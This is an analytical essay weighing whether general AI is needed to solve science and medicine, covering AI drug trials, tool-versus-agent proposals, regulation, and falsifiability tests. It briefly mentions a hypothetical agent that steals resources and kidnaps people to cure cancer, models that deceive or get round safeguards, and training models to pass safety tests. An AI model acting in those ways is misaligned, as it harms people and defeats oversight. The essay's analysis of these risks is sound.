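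Large drug companies take the work seriously. Isomorphic has partnerships with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. Fortune (2026) reported that the Lilly and Novartis partnerships focus on mutated proteins that have long resisted treatment, including some common in pancreatic and lung cancers. In November 2026 MSD agreed to combine its own data with IsoDDE for cancer research (Robinson, 2026). Isomorphic raised $5 billion the same month, bringing its total funding to more than $7.7 billion.

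Isomorphic Labs' timetable for clinical trials has slipped. In January 2025, Hassabis said at Davos that he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials" by the end of the year (Bloomberg, 2025, *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*). That July, the company's then president, Colin Murdoch, said it was preparing for human trials (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*). At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of that year (Reuters, 2026, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*).

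In May, Quartz (2026) reported him as saying that he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical trials, which come before any tests in people. This is hard to reconcile with his original words or Murdoch's. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its new funding on 17 November, it described positive pre-clinical results in cancer and immunology and said the money would help move its first programmes "towards clinical trials", but gave no date. Newsroom America reported on 4 December that the company had not yet begun any human trials.

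A year's delay is ordinary in this industry, and a company that spent much of its first five years building an engine may work faster now that it has one. But Hassabis also told the 2025 audience that Isomorphic was working on cutting drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". The usual estimates of a decade include human trials, which would have to almost disappear for the whole process to become that short. He may have meant only the design of a molecule, in which case he could be right and a ten-year programme would still take seven years.

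Amodei made a bolder forecast when he told investors before Anthropic's stock market flotation that AI could cure cancer within a decade. Doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called the timeline impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). MIT Technology Review made the same objection to his wider claim that Alzheimer's disease, heart attacks and mental illness would become "relics of the past". A drug that enters trials by 2029 could finish them by 2036, so "impossible" is too strong for a single drug. But most candidates fail, so ending several major diseases by then would require much higher success rates or much shorter trials, and probably both.

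### What trials show so far

Early evidence suggests that AI is better at making molecules safe enough to test than at making them work. A 2024 analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, examined the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. It found that 80 to 90 per cent of their molecules passed Phase 1, well above the industry's historical average. About 40 per cent passed Phase 2, close to the average, although few drugs had got that far.

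If the Phase 1 rate rises from 70 to 85 per cent and nothing else changes, about a fifth more candidates reach patients. Doubling the number would require improvements mainly in Phases 2 and 3. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, similarly wants to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage studies. He says AI already helps, but gradually.

*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that called the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase 2. Santoro (2026) argues that searching for molecules was never the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine. Drug development is slow, though,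 so some of the best AI-designed drugs may not have reached the later phases yet.

Individual drugs have had mixed results. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). The most encouraging case is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for a deadly scarring of the lungs. Channing and Ghosh say it was developed in under 18 months at about a tenth of the usual cost, but these figures can only cover the work before human trials. PharmaVoice reports that it improved lung function in a small Phase 2 study and is moving into a 52-week Phase 3 trial in China. So AI appears to have shortened the design stage, but the next trial alone will follow patients for a year.

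No AI-discovered drug had full US approval by October 2026. The closest, zasocitinib, should get a decision in early 2027. Even an approval would be ambiguous evidence, because its makers combined machine learning with ordinary physics-based simulation.

Premise 3 depends on why drugs fail in Phase 2. Often a molecule does what its designers intended, but changing that part of the body's chemistry doesn't help the patient because the designers misunderstood the disease. That misunderstanding could come from a shortage of intelligence, if the clues were already in the published data, or a shortage of data, if nobody had made the right measurements.

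The *Nature Reviews* paper leans towards a lack of good data as the main obstacle. Primack and Rychlewski say that records of how cells behave are sometimes too thin and usually too messy, and they quote the chemist Derek Lowe, who doubts whether anyone can clean them up for AI. One of the paper's co-authors writes in *Timmerman Report* that AlphaFold succeeded in a field whose data suited AI unusually well. Most of the problems that determine whether a drug helps a patient have much less usable data.

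### Could more intelligence get past the trials?

Amodei had answered this kind of objection in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay predicting a century of biological progress within a decade. He borrowed an idea from economics, the marginal return, which for intelligence is how much better a task goes when whoever does it is smarter and everything else stays the same. He accepted that the speed of the physical world, missing data and human institutions would hold back even a very capable AI at first. But he argued that it would find ways around these limits over time. For example, it could design better experiments, run laboratories and invent new ways of measuring things.

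He also argued that trials are slow partly because doctors have to evaluate drugs that barely work. This is his strongest point, and the statistics support it. A common rule of thumb puts the number of patients needed in each half of a trial at

n = 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, whereas one twice as effective needs only 100. A smarter designer who finds stronger drugs would therefore save time in the trials as well as before them.

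The saving has limits. If a side effect strikes one patient in a thousand, a trial needs about 3,000 people taking the drug to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, however well the drug works. If a disease progresses over years, doctors may need to follow patients for years to know whether a drug has slowed it.

AI has helped find a way around the delay in at least one case. BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and Channing and Ghosh note that US regulators authorised it within a year. Doctors already knew a lot about the drug's safety, and the pandemic made authorisation urgent. The same shortcut isn't available for a new molecule, because it has no safety record in people.

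The evidence that AI can improve experiments is weaker, since the agents in *EurekaBench* often failed to run the next experiment that should have followed from their own results. AI-directed robots can speed up some laboratory work, but cells still take time to grow.

Companies are also using AI in clinical trials. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a large drug company that relies on Claude to predict whether expensive trials will succeed. Accurate predictions could raise success rates by stopping bad trials early, but cancelling a trial doesn't create a drug that works. A September review in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering* suggested using AI to recruit patients and decide sooner which treatments deserve more testing. Nordqvist (2026) says in *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* that the tools still need validation.

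The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help mainly with paperwork and statistics, not with the hard part, enrolling patients at hundreds or thousands of sites around the world. Another investor, Robert Nelsen, thinks AI will transform the industry, but only with faster regulation and more data about cells and populations. Governments and patients would have to supply much of that.

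Anthropic and Isomorphic are spending on more than intelligence. Amodei has been hiring biologists and buying biotech companies, and Isomorphic will put part of its $5 billion into facilities for clinical development. This fits Amodei's argument if AI makes those investments more productive, but it also shows that neither company expects a better model to be enough.

Trials delay a cure without making it impossible, so they weaken the efficiency version of the two-step argument more than the sufficiency version. Replacing trials with simulations of the human body would bring the largest gain. But nobody has a reliable simulation of even one human cell, and regulators would need to see simulated patients predict the results of many real trials before they could rely on them to test a new drug.

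## Could specialised systems bring the same benefits at lower risk?

Premise 6 is that the gain from general AI outweighs the risk and the cost. The gain that matters here is what general AI would add beyond the best set of specialised systems that the same money and talent could produce, and those systems would do a lot of good too. In medicine, this extra benefit may be much smaller than the total benefit of general AI, because a new drug has to go through human trials whichever kind of AI designed it.

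### What premise 6 has to show

Let B_G be the expected benefit of building general AI, and R_G its expected harm, including what it costs. Let B_S and R_S be the same quantities for the best specialised programme over the same period. General AI is the better choice only if

B_G − B_S > R_G − R_S

Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute to debate AGI*, quotes Hassabis, Legg and Manyika as wanting to ensure that AGI's "benefits to society far outweigh any risks". General AI could meet that standard and still be a worse choice than specialised systems. Suppose general AI would bring 100 units of benefit and 40 of harm, and the specialised programme 80 and 5. The specialised programme would then have a net benefit of 75, compared with 60 for general AI, because general AI would add 20 units of benefit but 35 of harm.

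Waiting for general AI would also do harm, mostly to sick people. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose general AI would prevent 20 million of those deaths a year and specialised systems 8 million, and that choosing the specialised programme delays general AI by ten years. The delay would then lead to 120 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 1.5 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. If the risk is thought to be negligible, however, the deaths from waiting are a reason to want general AI soon.

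### Four alternatives

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured a growing collection of systems that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can take on almost any task, although no single system has open-ended goals. A translation program might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is still to turn one text into another.

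Drexler applied this to curing cancer. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent agent that pursued this goal by stealing resources, covering the planet in robotic laboratories and kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replied that nobody would naturally develop biomedical research as a single task. Different systems could model cells, run experiments and compare research proposals, while people kept control of budgets, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as the law often already requires. He saw no clear technical advantage in giving the whole job to one agent. The difficulty is in joining the parts, where cell biologists have struggled. Drexler counts coordination as one more service, but it might need much of the broad judgment that people hope to get from general AI.

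The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objects to completing the first step, solving intelligence, on the present course. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) cites DeepMind, with its two-step mission, as an example of a company founded to build AGI. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build systems with one or two of these properties, which he calls Tool AI, though he thinks those with two need careful management. AlphaGo, for instance, was superhuman but narrow. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties.

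In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre argues that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI. He says physics already has physicists, so it needs better tools for them more than it needs an artificial physicist. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is much safer than rushing, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of a safe AGI that came later. Whether almost everyone could do so depends on how long the wait is. At present death rates, about 7 per cent of the people now alive would die within ten years, and far more within thirty.

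In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and his colleagues propose an intelligent system without agency, which they call "Scientist AI". It would form theories to explain data and answer questions about them, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer is, but it would not pursue goals in the world. To keep it from doing so, they suggest fixing its training objective independently of real-world events, so that it could not improve its score by changing them. They also suggest limiting it to questions about hypothetical situations, to reduce its influence through its answers.

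Scientists could use such a system in research, and developers could use it to check an AI agent's proposed actions. Bengio and colleagues also want it to help build superintelligent AI more safely, so they propose building this system first rather than permanently banning superintelligent AI. But they describe a design, and nobody can tell from a design how well the system would do science compared with an agent.

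The fourth proposal comes from Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he argued for very capable systems that work on particular problems within set limits, instead of one unlimited and highly autonomous machine. A main example was medical superintelligence, which would diagnose the full range of diseases at expert level and help plan care. Microsoft had reported in June 2025 that its diagnostic system solved 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult published cases, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books averaged about 20 per cent. But this specialised system got that result by having a general model, OpenAI's o3, play several medical roles.

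Of the four proposals, only Suleyman's limits AI mainly by field. Drexler and Bengio would allow a system to know as much as possible about everything, but they worry about a machine that acts on its own goals. If a Scientist AI worked, it would support much of Hassabis's case, because a broad AI would be solving problems across the sciences. It would also be evidence against the assumption that such an AI has to act autonomously. The choice in premise 6 is therefore partly about breadth and partly about autonomy, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

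### Would the tools stay tools?

The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave the best-known reason for doubt in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, while an agent acts at once. In trading, for example, an agent's owner will beat a rival whose system has to wait for a person. Branwen also argued that agents are better at thinking, because they can choose which data to look at, which calculations to run, when to consult a database and when to stop. A system that must learn from whatever data people give it will learn more slowly.

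Events since then have mostly supported his view. Jedlička writes that the boundary between scientific assistants and agents is "increasingly porous", and cites the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as assistants that already do some of an agent's work. Drexler had expected broad, self-directed agents to be harder to build than collections of services, which would have left little reason to build them. Language models weakened that argument, because one model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and developers can turn it into an agent by giving it software to operate and letting it run.

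AlphaFold is a partial exception. Six years after its success at CASP, it still takes in a sequence and returns a structure. Acting in the world would not make its predictions more accurate, so nobody has had a reason to make it an agent. But an agent can now run AlphaFold in place of a chemist. The pressure Branwen described applies more to the person in charge of the tools than to the tools. It is probably strongest in messy problems, where choosing the next experiment is much of the work. The agents in *EurekaBench* were poor at this, but a system that could not run experiments at all would have been worse.

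His argument is about what people will do if nobody stops them. It doesn't show that tools can't deliver the benefits, and Aguirre could accept all of it as the reason governments need to set limits. The Future of Life Institute says Aguirre's more recent essays propose combining purpose-built tools with legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation. Such rules would have to hold even when people had strong incentives to break them. Drexler thought agents offered society little that services could not, but a person who just wants money could gain a lot from an agent that earns it unsupervised. Drexler listed money-making agents with open-ended goals among the hardest problems.

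### Competition between companies and states

According to McDowell, Hassabis has described AI development as "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, with a rivalry between states on top of it. Aguirre likewise thinks companies are racing for a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and that governments privately compare AGI with nuclear weapons. People usually conclude that restraint is pointless because someone else will go ahead.

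If a rival builds general AI anyway, a company that holds back prevents little of the risk but also gives up little of the benefit. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that there is an 80 per cent chance the rival will go ahead. Holding back then avoids only a fifth of the extra harm, or 7 units, and gives up a fifth of the extra benefit, or 4 units. Holding back is still the better choice, although it achieves much less.

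The answer changes if the rival is more careless. Suppose its general AI would do 50 units of harm instead of 40, for a net benefit of 50. If the careful company holds back, the expected net benefit is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 75, or 55 units. If the careful company builds general AI and its system replaces the rival's, the net benefit is 60. So competition can justify building general AI, but only if the company really is more careful and its system displaces the careless one. Every company has an interest in believing that it is the careful one. Even if it is, the advantage may disappear if its entry makes everyone hurry.

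Drexler granted that speed would push people to give AI direct control of tactical decisions, as they do with defensive missiles and high-frequency trading, but he argued that they would have less reason to hand over large strategic ones. Those decisions take longer, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead give a leader excellent options to choose from. Leaders would also be reluctant to give up their authority. This argument is more persuasive for a head of state deciding whether to go to war than for a company that makes thousands of small decisions a day and would find it expensive to check each one.

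Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But governments would need to tighten a cap on computing regularly, as developers learn to get the same ability from less of it. They may also have little time. Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that dangerous cyber capabilities, and far more serious biological and nuclear ones, could be in open-source models within 18 months, where no government could control them.

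### Who would pay for the science?

Another reply is that sales of general models to programmers and office workers can fund research that would never attract investors. The same models are also available to scientists who study diseases too rare to interest drug companies. A purely specialised programme would lose both advantages.

The history of AlphaFold makes this less convincing. Google earned most of its income from advertising, so it could afford to support DeepMind's work on proteins long before it had a general model to sell. Governments paid for most of the protein structures used to train AlphaFold. Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with specialised models, has also attracted outside investors, so people will pay for specialised science if they expect a return. Aguirre predicts that Tool AI would still be "an enormous industry", with companies competing to make smaller systems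 better and more varied, though he doesn't estimate its size.

Revenue from general models counts towards B_G only to the extent that it pays for research that would otherwise go unfunded. Companies also spend much of it on the next general model. The reply is therefore strongest for science with no commercial market, but governments could fund that directly.

### Specialised systems can be dangerous too

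In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company described an experiment with a specialised program that designed molecules and normally marked down any that seemed likely to be toxic. They changed it to reward toxicity instead, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored as highly dangerous, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. The experiment showed that a program for finding medicines could be made to design poisons with a few changes, even though it was neither general nor autonomous.

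R_S is therefore well above zero, and it would grow with the programme, because matching the medical benefits of general AI would take many more specialised models of toxins, viruses and the immune system than exist today. Drexler listed risks from his services, such as bad actors, addictive products and groups of services that might together start to behave like an agent. Bratton and colleagues, who expect AGI to come from societies of agents, argue that people will have to learn to govern such networks. Aguirre compares tools with chainsaws, which can hurt people but aren't dangerous in the way that a pet tiger is. His answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe".

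This helps the case for general AI less than it first appears, because a general AI could use the specialised models or build new ones. *Engineering the future* notes that someone who wants chemical weapons has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable and obedient agent might remove that obstacle, which a design program leaves in place. General AI might also help defenders detect attacks and develop vaccines faster, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

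### Hassabis's standards body

In the July 2026 essay in which he promised an era of abundance, Hassabis also warned of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and the difficulty of controlling systems that improve themselves. He was confident that people could solve the technical problems, but only with enough time, and he said the field was not allowing enough.

He proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, according to Axios. Leading laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in areas such as biology and hacking, and for signs that a model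 deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write their own, so that companies could not train their models to pass. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis hoped the proposed regulator would be running before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that Suleyman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea within days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that its effectiveness would depend on details that officials and companies were still deciding. Amodei has called for a stronger regulator, a government agency that could block unsafe models, as the aviation regulator can ground aircraft.

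A body like this would help with premise 6 by lowering R_G. In the earlier example, general AI becomes the better choice if safeguards reduce its expected harm from 40 units to below 25, which might happen if the tests work and the laboratories comply. But the tests come shortly before release, and a company may use a model internally for months before then, including to build its successor. Hassabis named self-improving systems as a risk, and a check before release would be too late to prevent some of the harm they could cause.

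The tests would also establish only whether a model is safe enough to release, not whether a narrower system could bring the same benefit with less risk. In medicine, by contrast, many trials compare a new drug with the best existing treatment. The plan also exempts every model below the frontier, and gives start-ups and universities as examples of who might build such models. Unless the body chose its benchmarks carefully, it might never test a model that can only design viruses.

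In the essay, Hassabis assumes that AGI will arrive. He writes of a "precious window before AGI arrives" and of stewarding it safely into the world, and his slowdown would only delay it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, similarly describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", whereas Aguirre calls superintelligence "far from inevitable". If Hassabis and Amodei are right, nobody can choose a purely specialised programme, and it is sensible to make general AI as safe as possible. But that would be true whether or not general AI is the best way to solve other problems, so it doesn't support the two-step argument's claim that the world should choose to build it.

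Hassabis may well have made the comparison himself, since he has said he would have preferred a slower route with more systems like AlphaFold along the way. But his proposal doesn't require any company to make it. Aguirre's liability rules come closer to doing so, because they would make developers pay for the harm done by highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems while protecting those who build more limited ones. A company that wanted to cure a disease would then have a financial reason to first check whether a specialised system could do it.

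## What would show the argument to be false?

If Hassabis is right that general AI will arrive within a few years, people will soon want to know whether it is solving everything else, as proponents of the two-step argument promised, but the slogan contains almost nothing they can check.

### How the slogan escapes refutation

The argument is hard to falsify because it has no threshold for when a problem counts as solved. CASP's organisers declared protein structure solved for single chains, yet nobody can say in general how a protein folds or how it moves afterwards. There is also no list of the problems that "everything" includes, so a defender can always count only the ones that went well.

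The second step also has no date. For the first step, Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, and by October he had shortened that forecast. Those forecasts can be proved wrong, but if AGI arrives in 2029 and Alzheimer's disease is still incurable in 2045, a defender can say that the second step needs longer.

When a specialised system solves a hard problem, a defender of the argument can say that the problem was never messy. After AlphaFold, for example, it was easy to describe protein structure as a search with a clear objective. When an AI system fails, a defender can say that it was not yet general. A fixed definition of AGI would limit this excuse, and in February 2026 Hassabis told an audience at the Indian Institute of Science that his had never changed (transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat*). That is nearly true, apart from the "almost" in his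 2024 essay with Manyika. Others use a less demanding definition. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying in September that humanity had entered the age of AGI. If so, the second step has begun and people can start judging its results, but by Hassabis's definition it is too early to do so.

Sceptics, too, can explain away evidence against their view. When general AI solves a problem, they can say it wasn't a real test because the solution was easy to check, or they can credit a specialised tool the AI used. Varun Mayya, who moderated the February conversation, admitted that new models had felt like AGI to him until he raised his standard for it.

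### Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it. One of his main examples was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian figure. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and a clearly different result would have counted against the theory. Popper contrasted relativity with the psychology of Freud and Adler, whose followers seemed able to explain any behaviour.

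The slogan fails Popper's test of falsifiability because no result could count against it. That is forgivable in a slogan, but it means that people can't cite AlphaFold as evidence for the claim.

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought scientists are right to keep a good theory when a few facts don't fit it. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which its supporters may revise. A programme is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the revisions only explain failures away.

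Astronomy has examples of both. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. They then tried the same idea on Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly wrong, and looked for a planet they called Vulcan. They never found it, and general relativity later explained the orbit without it. Proposing Vulcan was fair because astronomers knew where to look for it, but continuing to believe in it after decades of failed searches would have been evasion.

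Hassabis has revised the argument's supporting assumptions and now accepts that specialised systems could come before AGI, provided that research on general methods supplies the ideas. If he is right, laboratories pursuing general AI should keep producing systems as useful as AlphaFold, and sooner than equally well-funded teams with narrower aims. He has said there should be twenty AlphaFolds. If there are still only two or three in 2035, and other teams made them, his revision will look like a failed attempt to save the argument.

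A defender can also fairly say that protein structure was never messy, if they list which problems are messy before anyone solves them. Hassabis's criteria for problems that suit AI could help with the list. If a problem failed those criteria beforehand, a defender could hardly call it clean after a specialised system solved it.

### What would count for and against each version

The necessity version claims only that *some* major problems need general AI. Popper pointed out that a bare claim that something exists can't be refuted, because nobody can look everywhere. A single problem that general AI couldn't solve would refute the sufficiency version, but without a deadline, any unsolved problem might still be solved later. Both versions need to specify problems and dates before they can be tested. Testing the efficiency version also requires a record of costs.

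| Version | Would count heavily against it | Would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | People with specialised systems solve a problem that defenders had named in advance as needing general AI | Well-funded specialised teams fail at the problem for many years, and general AI then solves it with the same data |
| Efficiency | On equal budgets, specialised teams solve most of a fixed list of problems at least as soon as general AI does | General AI solves most of the list sooner or more cheaply, even after paying its share of what it cost to build |
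| Sufficiency | Twenty years after a system passes an agreed test of generality, a disease on the list still has no cure | Within twenty years the system solves nearly everything on a list its makers did not choose, including problems that needed new data or long trials |

The words "with the same data" matter because if general AI succeeded just after biologists had published a huge new collection of measurements, those measurements might explain the success.

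### A test with three teams

One contest could produce several of these observations. A panel of scientists with no stake in the result would publish a list of messy problems before choosing any teams. The main problem would be building a virtual cell. Others might be finding out how the minimal bacterium JCVI-syn3A separates its chromosomes and which solid could replace the liquid electrolyte in lithium batteries. Laboratories could check answers to these within a few years, whereas a cure for Alzheimer's disease would take too long to test.

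The first team would be people with specialised models. They could use AlphaFold and train their own models, but not use a general model, even to write code. The second would be general agents with no scientists and no ready-made scientific models, though the agents could build some. The third would be general agents with the same specialised models as the first team.

The first and third teams would differ only in whether people or agents were in charge, and the second and third only in whether they started with specialised models. Comparing the first with the second would be less useful because they would differ in both ways.

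Equal budgets are hard to arrange. In *EurekaBench*, the test of scientific insight, the human scientists had no matching budget. Geng and colleagues list a cost of about $24 for Claude Fable 5.1, apparently per task, which would buy very little of a scientist's time. A fairer contest might give each team five years and $100 million to cover salaries, computing and experiments, with one contractor running every team's experiments at the same prices. The agent teams could use their savings on salaries to fund more experiments. They would pay the ordinary rental price for their models, and the organisers would publish a second set of accounts that included a share of the models' development costs.

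For the virtual cell, an independent laboratory would wait until the teams had handed in their predictions, then alter genes and add drugs in types of cell that the teams had no data on. Geng and colleagues blocked their agents from looking up the research behind each task but could not rule out that the research was in the models' training data. Running the experiment after the predictions are in would ensure that the models had no access to the results.

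The pass mark could be based on the small differences between two laboratories' results when they run the same experiment. A team would pass if its predictions were about as close to the first laboratory's results as the second laboratory's results were. Its predictions would also have to beat the simple averages and sums that have matched or outperformed deep-learning models in perturbation prediction.

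But a published score would turn the virtual cell into a clean problem. The teams would optimise the formula without having to decide what to measure and model, which is the hardest part of the work. So the panel should tell them only the purpose, to predict what biologists will find when they change a cell. Cancer researchers, developmental biologists and microbiologists would write the questions and keep them and the scoring rules sealed until the end. Each team would also submit an explanation of its model for separate marking, because good predictions can come with poor explanations, as they did in *EurekaBench*.

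| Who passes on the virtual cell | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Only people with specialised models | A virtual cell does not need general AI, and these agents direct research less well than people |
| Only agents with specialised models | Agents use the tools better than people do, which supports the efficiency version, but they still need the tools |
| Both teams with specialised models | A virtual cell does not need general AI, and the specialised models are doing essential work |
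| Both agent teams, but not the people | Ready-made specialised models are not essential, and the two-step argument gets its strongest support |
| All three teams | The necessity version is false for the cell, and time and cost decide the efficiency version |
| Nobody | Probably little about either route, since the shortage may be of data |

A contest with only one team of each kind could mislead, because the result might reflect the talent of the team members. AlQuraishi gave most of the credit for AlphaFold 2 to the particular people on the team. Five teams of each kind would give a much more reliable result, but would cost far more.

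The agents of 2026 are also not AGI by Hassabis's definition, so their failure would not refute a claim about AGI. The organisers would have to repeat the contest as better agents appeared. Success by the people with specialised models would count straight away, however good the agents were.

### How far should one result move a belief?

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a virtual cell needs general AI. If it does, a specialised team might still have a 5 per cent chance of being judged to have succeeded by the set date, because the judges could pass a model that doesn't deserve it. If it doesn't, the team's chance might be 40 per cent, since the problem is very hard in any case. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

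If the team succeeds, the new belief is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.025 / 0.225 ≈ 11%

If the team fails, it is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 61%

Success by the specialised teams would lower the belief that general AI is necessary by 39 percentage points, while failure would raise it by only 11. Success is eight times as likely if general AI is unnecessary (40 per cent against 5). Failure is weaker evidence because specialised teams would usually fail either way, so it is only about 1.6 times as likely if general AI is necessary (95 per cent against 60). This difference doesn't favour the sceptic overall, because the chance of success before the contest is only 22.5 per cent, which makes the large fall much less likely than the small rise. Weighted by their chances, the two possible new beliefs average exactly 50 per cent, the same as the starting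 belief.

Raising the belief to about 91 per cent would take five failures in a row, and the attempts would have to be independent, which they probably wouldn't be. If all five teams lacked the same measurements, the later failures would add little evidence beyond the first.

The figures also depend on the specialised team's resources. Suppose it has enough time and money for an 80 per cent chance of success if general AI is unnecessary. Its failure then raises the belief that general AI is necessary to 83 per cent. If poor funding cuts that chance to 10 per cent, failure raises the belief to just over 51 per cent, which hardly justifies the cost of the contest. Anyone who hopes to show that science needs general AI therefore has a reason to want specialised systems to be well funded.

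People who start with different beliefs can honestly disagree after seeing the same result. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that a virtual cell needs general AI would still be 53 per cent sure after one success by the specialised team. They would not be evading the result, because their confidence would have fallen a long way. It would be evasive to say after the success that the cell was never messy, which amounts to changing the 5 per cent to 40 per cent once the result is in. If the team's chance of success is 40 per cent whether or not the cell needs general AI, neither success nor failure should change the belief. Someone who makes this change can therefore no longer cite the failures of specialised cell models as evidence for general AI.

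### The Einstein test

According to IISc, Hassabis suggested testing for AGI by training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought it clear that today's systems would fail. A month earlier, he had told Kantrowitz that AGI must be able to produce a new theory of physics, and that solving a problem like protein folding, or any number of Paul Erdős's mathematical puzzles, was not enough.

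Reports of the test differ. 程 gives a cutoff of 1901 and a target of Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². Jeannot suggests a similar thought experiment, with data up to 1905 and special relativity as the target. These are quite different tasks from the 1911 version, because by then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that, within a small region, gravity is indistinguishable from acceleration. A model with the 1911 cutoff could therefore start from his first steps towards general relativity, whereas one with the 1901 cutoff would have none of his work on either theory.

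Several people tried something like it in 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises an account in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then described phenomena to it such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, producing plausible period physics without any sign of understanding it. The training text for a related model, *GPT-1905*, stops just before Einstein's major papers of 1905, so that model can draw on Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron.

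A tester can easily help too much. Anyone who supplies Einstein's lift thought experiment has already picked out the idea that mattered, which a physicist in 1911 had to find among many other puzzles. With enough hints like this, the test becomes another problem that people have defined in advance.

The other danger is that later knowledge leaks into the model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a present-day model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events, so researchers have to train a new model on old text. The largest so far is talkie, with 13 billion adjustable numbers and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*). Willison notes that its makers raise Hassabis's question about general relativity as a research aim. But 张 reports that the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, since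 old documents often carry wrong dates and digitising them adds errors. If such a model produced general relativity, it might have found the theory in a misdated book. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their text heavily and built a set of 2,344 historical events, partly to check that the model's knowledge stops at its cutoff.

Strict filtering leaves less text to train on. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens, while the leading general models train on trillions. Talkie and *GPT-1905* also learned only from English, and Einstein published his theories in German. Their failures, like that of an underfunded team in the Bayesian example, would therefore be likely whether or not a larger model could pass.

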